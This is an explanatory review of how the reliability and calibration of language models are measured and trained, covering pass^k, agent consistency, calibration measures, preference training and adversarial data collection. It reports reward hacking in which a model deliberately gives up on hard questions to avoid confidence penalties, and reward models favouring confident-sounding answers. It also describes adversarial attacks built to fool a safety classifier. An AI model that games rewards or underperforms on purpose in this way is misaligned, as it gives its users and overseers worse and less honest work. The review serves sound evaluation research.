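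The researchers wrote new seed questions and tried each one four times on five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

The main measure of reliability is family pass^4. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Under family pass@4, the corresponding measure of capability, a model gets credit if it can solve the family at least once. The researchers sampled six answers per question. Under the *τ-bench* formula, a question with five right answers out of six has a pass^4 of C(5,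 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, so one wrong answer can reduce a family's credit by two-thirds.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and scored 100% on family pass@4. They averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a single-try accuracy of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. If its errors were spread evenly and independently over all the questions, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small share of the families, which makes it more like model B than model A. Its family pass@4 was perfect, so it can solve even those families but doesn't always do so.

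GPT-6.2 Astra failed 7.6% of families, but this isn't an estimate of how often it fails on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only seeds that some model had failed. The selection also exaggerates the gap between pass@4 and pass^4, because it removed many questions that a model never gets wrong, where both measures are 100%.

Some questions entered the benchmark by chance. With five models and four attempts each, a question had 20 opportunities to produce an error. If every model failed it 1% of the time, it would have an 18% chance of being kept. Such questions make the benchmark easier than its selection rule suggests. They reflect the same kind of accidental failure that *Beat the AI* found when it retrained BERT.

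Comparisons between models are safer than the absolute scores because every model was given the same questions, but the choice of panel could affect the comparisons too. Four of the five panel models came from Google and Anthropic, so the questions may include more of the mistakes that those companies' models tend to make. OpenAI's models took the top two places, and the panel could have contributed to their lead, although nothing in the results shows that it did.

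The scores also don't show that people are more dependable than the best models. Faisal reports that a seed question was kept only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, which removed the questions people found hardest. Even so, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the top models' single-try accuracy. At that rate, a person answering four different questions would get all four right only 68% of the time, assuming independent errors.

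*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 79 of the exam's 136 families include images, and Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with image questions than with text. The exam's headline figures are therefore weaker evidence about written constraints than they appear to be. Only 13 families test strict instructions, so a single family changes that category's score by nearly 8 points.

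### Are agents becoming more reliable as they improve?

Rabanser and colleagues asked this about agents, models that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a database. They borrowed their categories from fields like aviation and nuclear power, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

- **Consistency** is whether the agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
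- **Robustness** is whether it still works when tools fail, data formats change or the user rephrases the request.
- **Predictability** is whether its stated confidence indicates when it will succeed.
- **Safety** is how often it breaks rules, such as one against unauthorised changes, and how much harm results.

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. For T tasks, each run K times, it is

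C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

where p̂ₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. The score for one task is 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half the runs succeed. With five runs, the possible values are:

| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Measuring consistency over five runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its five runs will sometimes all succeed or all fail, and its average score is 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues corrected an error in this calculation after an early version of the paper, so figures quoted from that version may differ.

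They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files. From τ-bench, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, and then again with paraphrased instructions, altered data formats and a 20% chance of tool faults.

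Reliability rose much less than accuracy. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. They handled tool faults and format changes well, but some models were much more sensitive to paraphrasing than others. Calibration improved in recent models, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

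Outcome consistency is a problem for this comparison because it doesn't distinguish steady success from steady failure. An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect score of 1. If a later version succeeds in four of the five, its score falls to 0.36, though users would prefer it. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the measure, whereas pass^k would stay the same or rise. This may also help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more, but smaller models may be failing the same tasks every time.

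Consistent failure is common enough to matter. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and looked for cases where an agent submitted the same wrong fix every time. The paper describes these as the most dangerous outcomes, because people tend to see consistency as a sign of quality.

The overall score also has less room to rise than accuracy does, because most models were already near the maximum for tool faults and format changes, which together make up two-ninths of the score. Some parts of reliability may therefore have improved even if the overall score rose only slightly, so the separate measures are more informative. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one way of running the agents on each. It also set the models' sampling randomness to zero where possible, which probably made them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

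The finding that agents often fail tasks they can sometimes do doesn't depend on how reliability is calculated. Rabanser and colleagues also saw it in the gap between pass@k and pass^k, and *Claw-Eval* and *Humanity's First Exam* found the same gap on very different tasks.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues point out that two equally accurate models can differ in reliability, because one may fail on the same identifiable tasks every time while the other fails on different ones. This difference would disappear if models were always right, so one could argue that developers should just pursue accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder. They add that high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show how a model will cope with small changes to its inputs.

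How much accuracy leaves undetermined depends on how many times someone relies on the model. The table uses the range from aᵏ to a.

| Average accuracy | Possible pass^4 | Possible pass^100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% to 60% | 0% to 60% |
| 90% | 66% to 90% | 0% to 90% |
| 99% | 96% to 99% | 37% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% to 99.9% | 90% to 99.9% |

At 99% accuracy, the objection is nearly right for someone who needs four successes in a row, since pass^4 could be only three points lower, but it is wrong for someone who needs a hundred. As models become more accurate, the problem shifts to longer sequences of use, and people tend to give better models longer and more repetitive work. The objection also doesn't account for changes in the request, because none of these ranges apply to wordings that weren't tested. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on IFEval but 78% on sets of related prompts, a gap that would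 have been hard to predict from the first score.

Accuracy is still a good first guide to reliability. The three most accurate models on *Humanity's First Exam* were also the three most reliable, in the same order. On any fixed set of tasks, pass^k can't exceed average accuracy. Measuring reliability separately is most useful once accuracy is so high that models score about the same. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) makes this case for CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, because accuracy was no longer useful for comparing the best agents on it.

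Sampling several responses and rejecting the bad ones can sometimes turn capability into reliability. Dong and colleagues found that this improved reliable@10 more than the other remedies they tried, and that it lifted Qwen3-4B above Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open model in their comparison. The method works only if bad responses can be recognised, which is harder for constraints that a program can't check.

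How much reliability a task needs depends on whether a person checks the result. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but it would be unacceptable if it acted alone. A secretary who rereads each message before sending it can tolerate model A's one failure in ten. If the school's system sends the messages automatically, one in ten will go out wrong, with no way to predict which.

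## How is calibration measured, and what does preference training do to it?

If a model gets one message in ten wrong, the school secretary can reread every message or accept the errors. A good confidence score would let the secretary reread only the doubtful ones. The score would need two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means the score matches how often the model is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination means right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, and training can improve one while damaging the other.

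### Three measures and one example

The usual calibration measures all start from a confidence c between 0 and 1 for each answer and a verdict y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the three standard measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

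ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and verdict:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

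AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Lower is better for the first two. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always gives 90% confidence. Its ECE is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. If it always gives 60% instead, the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.24. This doesn't help the secretary, because every message still has the same confidence number. The table adds two models that are also right 60% of the time but can distinguish an easier half of their answers (90% right) from a harder half (30% right).

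| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 95% on the easier half, 85% on the harder half | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 90% on the easier half, 30% on the harder half | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

The third model has the same ECE as the first but is much more useful, because its confidence can be corrected. A set of checked answers would show that it is right 30% of the time at 85% confidence and 90% of the time at 95% confidence. The second model has a perfect ECE, but this kind of correction can't improve it.

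The Brier score responds to both properties. If an answer's true chance of being right is p and the model reports c, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when c = p, so a model scores best by reporting its true chance. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. ECE isn't one, since a model can bring it to zero by always reporting its overall accuracy. ECE also changes with the choice of bins.

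Researchers disagree about which measure matters most. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, put more weight on AUROC because a model can score well on ECE by repeating its average accuracy. Liu and Wang's argument is stronger for deciding which messages to reread, because checked examples can be used to correct the scores but not their ranking. ECE matters more when a person acts on a single confidence score.

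### Three kinds of confidence

**Token probabilities** are the probabilities a model assigns to the words (or parts of words) it writes. They work well for multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. A message to parents has many equally good wordings, so each has a tiny probability even if the model is certain to meet every constraint. One workaround is to ask the model whether its answer is correct and measure the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

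**Stated confidence** is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is usually the only kind that a user sees.

**A reward model's confidence** comes from the gap between the scores it gives two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score 1 point higher means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers that response, and the model is calibrated if people choose it in 73% of such pairs. This probability can differ from the chance that the response is correct. If one of two messages has the wrong reply address, and annotators miss the error so often that they choose the correct message only 72% of the time, a perfectly calibrated reward model will give the correct message a 72% chance of being preferred, even though it is certainly the right one.

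Stated confidence and token probabilities can differ a lot within one model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The comparison favours token probabilities because the researchers had first rescaled them to fit the models' accuracy. Even after the researchers recalibrated stated confidence too, each measure helped predict when a model would decline to answer, so each carries some information that the other lacks.

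### Why training can make a model overconfident

One cause of overconfidence is the way answers are judged. Annotators who can't check an answer may go by how assured it sounds, and reward models can learn the same bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

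Another cause is a reward that counts only right answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give the same zero to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" even when p is only 5%. An all-or-nothing rubric creates the same incentive. On the film form with the undefined "Initial Exhibition Date", a guessed date will sometimes get the full reward, while asking the user gets nothing unless the rubric gives credit for it.

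Training also concentrates probability on the answer that wins most often. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions for which answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right 40% of the time, and gives each answer in those proportions. Its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but its answers are right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always answered A, it would be right 60% of the time. A reward for correctness therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, even though accuracy can't go above 60%.

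Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that DPO has a similar effect, because it rewards a relative gain over the reference model and not an accurate probability. The DPO loss shows how large the effect can be. If every label is correct, A wins 60% of the pairs, and the loss is lowest when

s(x, A) − s(x, B) = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The implicit reward is now calibrated, since it gives A a 60% chance of winning. But s is β times the logarithm of a probability ratio, so with β = 0.1, the odds of the model writing A instead of B must grow by a factor of exp(4.05), or about 58. They started at 1.5 to 1, so they end at about 86 to 1, and the model writes A 99% of the time. Real training usually stops well before this point, but it moves in this direction even when the annotators make no mistakes.

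### What the experiments found

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%, but the ECE of token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.22. The increase in ECE was smallest in Llama 3.1 70B (0.06 to 0.11) and largest in Gemma 3 4B (0.06 to 0.42). Post-training has several stages, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

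The researchers also found that models express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Moving the same answer from the model's turn to the user's improved calibration and lowered average confidence by 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for it. A developer who wants a model to check its own message could therefore submit the message as the user's.

Xie and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different types of training by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways: imitation of correct answers, DPO, and GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to each prompt. The data covered the seven benchmarks used for testing and included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks, with confidence taken from token probabilities.

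| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the averages only partly support this. Both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They explain the lower ECE by the rise in accuracy, since a model that stays equally confident while getting more answers right becomes less overconfident. This can't be the whole explanation, because on trivia questions without supporting documents, DPO cut ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell by a point.

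The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment tests a further round. Imitation may have done so well partly because it directly taught the model, on the tested tasks, which of its own answers were right.

The study also shows why calibration is useful. In one application, the model looked up documents only when its confidence fell below a threshold. The starting model's confidence scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After imitation training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the trained model looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the benefit of looking up all of them. A school could use a threshold in the same way to choose how many messages a person rereads.

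Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US competition, the average confidence from token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five benchmarks, the model's stated confidence changed as follows:

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
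|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.532 |

ECE improved here too, while discrimination, measured by AUROC, fell almost to chance. Ma and colleagues therefore emphasise another measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula it can't exceed ECE, but ECE after training was 0.248, so the researchers must have weighted the bins differently. The fall in AUROC is stronger evidence of harm.

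In both studies, training made the model more accurate but no better at recognising its own mistakes. Neither study shows that calibration always collapses, and a deliberate attempt to cause a collapse failed. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before training, the model tended to correct the planted answers, and 750 training steps may have been too few to change that.

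### Rewards that make honesty pay

A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, guessing earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The right penalty depends on the task. A wrong date in a message to 300 families does far more harm than asking the secretary one question.

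In a later version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues added such scoring rules to the prompts for 4,326 factual questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stakes rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that never answered.

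Developers can also train models with a reward for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

A finer method asks for a number with every answer and scores both. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared many such rewards. Two of them subtract a multiple k of the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness:

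right answer: 1 − k(1 − c)²; wrong answer: −kc²

If the model's stated confidence c equals its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). With k = 1 this equals p², which grows with p, so trying harder always raises the expected reward. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of −0.12 for its best attempt, but it can get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

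This happened with Qwen 2.5 3B. The table shows its accuracy on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With k = 2, the model gave up on hard questions most often. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another. A developer who tests a reward on a single dataset could therefore miss the problem, and edge cases are among the first requests a model would give up on. With k = 1, accuracy mostly stayed close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone, and confidence was well calibrated on the dataset for which Tan and colleagues plot it. Rewarding correctness alone led to the most overconfidence across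 most of the models and datasets.

Ma and colleagues reward the answer and the confidence separately. The model writes its solution, then a number for its confidence. They reward the words of the solution for correctness and the number for being close to a target. The target combines whether this solution was right with the share of right solutions among the eight sampled for that problem. That share is steadier than a single success or failure. This method raised accuracy to 60.8% and cut ECE to 0.128. An earlier method that put the Brier penalty into one combined reward reached a similar ECE of 0.139, but with an accuracy of 56.5%.

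All these rewards depend on judging each response right or wrong. On a multi-constraint task, a response could count as right if it met every constraint, but Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work.

### Preference pairs that differ only in confidence

Preference data can teach calibration directly if the two responses make the same claims with different confidence. Liu and Wang built such pairs for long factual answers:

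1. Llama 3.1 8B reasons about a question, then lists separate claims with a confidence for each, such as 0.9 for a birthplace and 0.3 for an unverified date.
2. An automatic checker compares each claim with evidence from the web.
3. Where confidence and evidence disagree, a larger model rewrites the reasoning about confidence and the number, and leaves the claim alone.
4. The corrected version becomes the chosen response, and the original becomes the rejected one.

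This is near-miss correction applied to confidence. The table shows the effect of DPO on these pairs for two tests.

| Test | Training stage | Accuracy of claims | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | Before | 78.1% | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| General questions | After | 82.5% | 0.159 | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| Biographies | Before | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.446 | 0.618 |
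| Biographies | After | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.266 | 0.688 |

Discrimination improved on both tests. The confidence scores became much more accurate for biographies, but the Brier score got worse for general questions. One plausible reason is that a preference pair trains the model to lower its confidence in a claim without specifying how far. DPO can overshoot the chosen response, so correcting the model from 0.9 to 0.3 may push its confidence below 0.3.

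Accuracy also rose, although both responses in each pair contained the same claims. The claims come after the rewritten reasoning, so their probabilities don't cancel exactly in the DPO loss, and training may have changed the model's claims as well as its expressed confidence.

Liu and Wang also tried joint training, with one GRPO reward for both correct claims and a good Brier score. With 16 samples per prompt, it reached an AUROC of 0.620 on general questions. About 95% of the confidence scores in joint training were above 0.9. They attribute these results to sampled answers differing mainly in their claims, which obscures differences in calibration. Using pairs of answers with the same claims avoids this problem.

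A collector could do the same for constraints with human verdicts. For example, the model could add a private note for the secretary under each message. If "we hope everyone feels better soon" hints at the reason for the cancellation, the chosen version would have the note "this line may hint at the reason", and the rejected version would have "all constraints met". For a message without a fault, the labels would be reversed. The data needs both kinds of pairs, or the model would learn to express doubt about everything. No study described here has tested such pairs.

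### Are newer models better calibrated?

Reports that post-training damages calibration seem to conflict with evidence that recent models are better calibrated. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence in their finished work had become noticeably better calibrated in recent models. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was overconfident by only 0.1 points.

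These findings are not directly comparable, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the same model before and after post-training, while the other two studies compared successive finished models. A company could damage calibration in one stage of training and repair it in another, or damage it less than it did a year earlier. The damage is also best documented in token probabilities, while the improvement is best documented in stated confidence, which a developer can train separately. Part of the improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time.

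Outsiders can't easily determine how preference training affects calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The improvement also depends on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about 82% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 or more, though its average stated confidence on those answers was about 98. The same model had been almost perfectly calibrated on portraits. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other material. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence above 80.

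Other comparisons are also mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated and that newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), three frontier Claude models stated their confidence more accurately than a model built to return probabilities, but 16 other language models stated theirs less accurately than that model did. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing how LLM judges were asked for their confidence improved calibration for nearly all of them and reduced accuracy mainly in older models.

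Discrimination has improved less consistently than calibration. It improved in the July portrait results, but Rabanser and colleagues saw no clear progress on GAIA, their test of web and file tasks, and some of the newest models did worse. Discrimination matters more than calibration to a secretary deciding which messages to reread.

### Edge cases and whole tasks

A model can have a low average calibration error and still be badly calibrated on edge cases. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to its answer to each of 1,000 requests. It is right on 90% of the 950 ordinary requests and 30% of the 50 edge cases. Its overall accuracy is 87%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.03, even though it is overconfident by 60 percentage points on the edge cases.

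Evidence from difficult tasks suggests this danger is real. After GRPO, Ma and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.105 on a standard mathematics test, where it got 88% right, and 0.593 on the 2025 AIME, where it got 28% right. Its average stated confidence on the AIME must still have been nearly 90%. For agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination got only modestly worse on harder tasks.

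Difficult problems aren't necessarily edge cases, and edge cases may look easy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closer to testing edge cases. It asked six models to pick out a teenager's writing, a task far from their usual work. Each model's stated confidence stayed in a narrow range. Confidence rose slightly with correctness for Claude Fable 5 (a correlation of 0.12), but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong. This is one odd task, but it suggests that a model may state its usual level of confidence even when a task is unfamiliar.

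None of these studies measured a model's confidence that a response meets all of its constraints. Confidence in each constraint isn't a substitute, since a model that is rightly 95% confident of meeting each of 20 constraints should be much less confident of meeting them all. Multiplying the separate confidences can underestimate the chance of meeting them all, because missed constraints tend to cluster in the same tasks. A collector should therefore ask for the model's confidence in the whole response and compare it with whether the response met every constraint.

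That comparison needs many checked responses. If a model says 90% for 50 edge cases and 40 responses pass, its true pass rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, so the test can't clearly show that it is overconfident. The verdicts must also be right. When Rabanser and colleagues left out tasks with faulty answer keys, agents looked much better calibrated, because confident right answers had been counted as mistakes. Conversely, an annotator who overlooks a broken constraint makes an overconfident model look calibrated.

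When a request is missing information, it is unclear even what a confidence score refers to. A model filling in the film form might be sure of the festival date but unsure whether the date belongs on the form. Looking up more facts would resolve doubt about the date, but only the user can resolve doubt about what to include. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should say with full confidence that it lacks information, or give its best guess with a confidence near zero. A collector has to decide which behaviour is correct before annotators label any pairs, or they will reward both.

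## Does training on collected failures make models more reliable, or more capable in general?

Training on collected failures usually reduces similar failures. It is less clear whether the model also becomes more reliable on other requests, because a higher score can have several causes and few studies separate them.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 preference pairs from requests on which a model broke a constraint, trains the model on them, and sees its scores rise. Any other 1,000 pairs might have had the same effect. To find out, the developer has to train a second copy of the original model on 1,000 ordinary pairs from the same annotators. If both copies improve equally, collecting failures gave no additional benefit.

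Researchers should then run the same tests on both copies. New requests of the same kind as the collected failures show whether the model learned the intended behavior. Requests that tend to fail for other reasons show whether the improvement carries over to them, and ordinary requests show whether the training made the model worse at those.

The score before training needs to come from a fresh run of the model on the collected prompts. If a model fails each of 1,000 prompts 10% of the time, and a collector keeps the 100 or so it failed on the first attempt, the same model would pass about 90 of them on a second attempt. A developer who used the first attempts as the score before training would see a rise from 0% to about 90% without any training.

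Repeated attempts also show what kind of improvement took place. Suppose the model always succeeds on 20 of 100 test tasks, succeeds half the time on 40, and always fails the other 40. The table shows some ways its scores could change.

| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 22.5% | 60% |
| Pure reliability gain | 56% | 46.2% | 60% |
| Pure capability gain | 56% | 24.5% | 92% |
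| Gain confined to the test: collected kind of failure | 56% | 46.2% | 60% |
| Gain confined to the test: other kinds of failure | 40% | 22.5% | 60% |

With the reliability gain, the model succeeds 90% of the time on the 40 tasks it used to pass half the time, but it can't do any new ones. With the capability gain, it succeeds half the time on 32 tasks it used to always fail. Ordinary accuracy (pass@1) is 56% in both cases, so the difference appears only in the other two columns. Testing whether the gain extends beyond the kind of failure in the training data requires tasks with other kinds of failure.

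### A randomized trial of adversarial questions

The best-controlled evidence comes from *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), which studied question-answering models like those in *Beat the AI*. The study randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT would get wrong, and another did the same with ELECTRA. Workers in both groups earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The third group wrote ordinary questions. All three groups worked from the same passages, and each worker wrote five questions per passage.

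The researchers built three training sets of equal size. For each passage, the first set included the questions BERT had answered incorrectly, the second included the same number chosen at random from all the questions the BERT group had written about it, and the third included the same number of ordinary questions. They also tried adding each set to 23,100 existing questions.

The table shows how often RoBERTa, a model none of the writers had faced, gave exactly the right answer. The adversarial test uses questions from *Beat the AI* that an earlier copy of RoBERTa had answered incorrectly. The last column is the average across 12 datasets from other sources.

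| Training questions | Adversarial test | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated BERT | 21.9% | 38.0% |
| Same writers, whether or not they defeated BERT | 21.3% | 42.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| Existing questions only | 15.7% | 46.6% |
| Existing, plus those that defeated BERT | 25.2% | 42.2% |
| Existing, plus same writers | 24.6% | 47.0% |
| Existing, plus ordinary | 16.1% | 47.7% |

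Training on BERT's failures greatly improved results on the adversarial test but worsened them on the other datasets, even when the researchers mixed the failures with twice as many existing questions. BERT itself did significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on its own failures.

Most of the harm came from throwing away the questions that BERT had answered correctly. Adding a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers produced gave nearly the full benefit on the adversarial test and lowered scores elsewhere by only 0.7 points, compared with adding ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to defeat a model may matter more than succeeding.

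The mix of questions may explain why. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those BERT had gotten wrong. BERT was probably good at dates, so a set made only of its failures contained few questions about them. Someone collecting failures on reply instructions should therefore probably also keep some that the model followed.

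The trial also shows why one training run isn't enough. After training on the questions it had previously answered incorrectly, BERT answered an average of 47.5% of the ordinary test questions correctly over ten runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of 10 points. RoBERTa's results varied much less.

A single round of collection may also be too short a test. In both *Beat the AI* and this trial, people wrote examples against models that didn't change during collection. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages, with a model that improved as the data grew. Training on adversarial examples led to fewer errors on an expert-written test than training on ordinary ones. But the test used the same passages as the training data, so it shows only that many rounds can cover a narrow area well.

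### Aiming for almost no failures

A year later, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to push a failure rate close to zero (*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, 2022). A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. A failure was a continuation with an injury that the classifier let through.

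The researchers collected failures in three rounds. Contractors first wrote them by hand, then GPT-3 paraphrased those examples, and finally contractors used a tool that suggested word changes likely to fool the classifier. The researchers removed one ordinary text for each attack they added, so every version of the classifier trained on the same number of texts (166,210), as a fair test requires.

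After training, contractors with the tool took 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. Training on the hand-written attacks and paraphrases also slowed later tool-assisted attacks, so some of the benefit carried over to a new method of attack.

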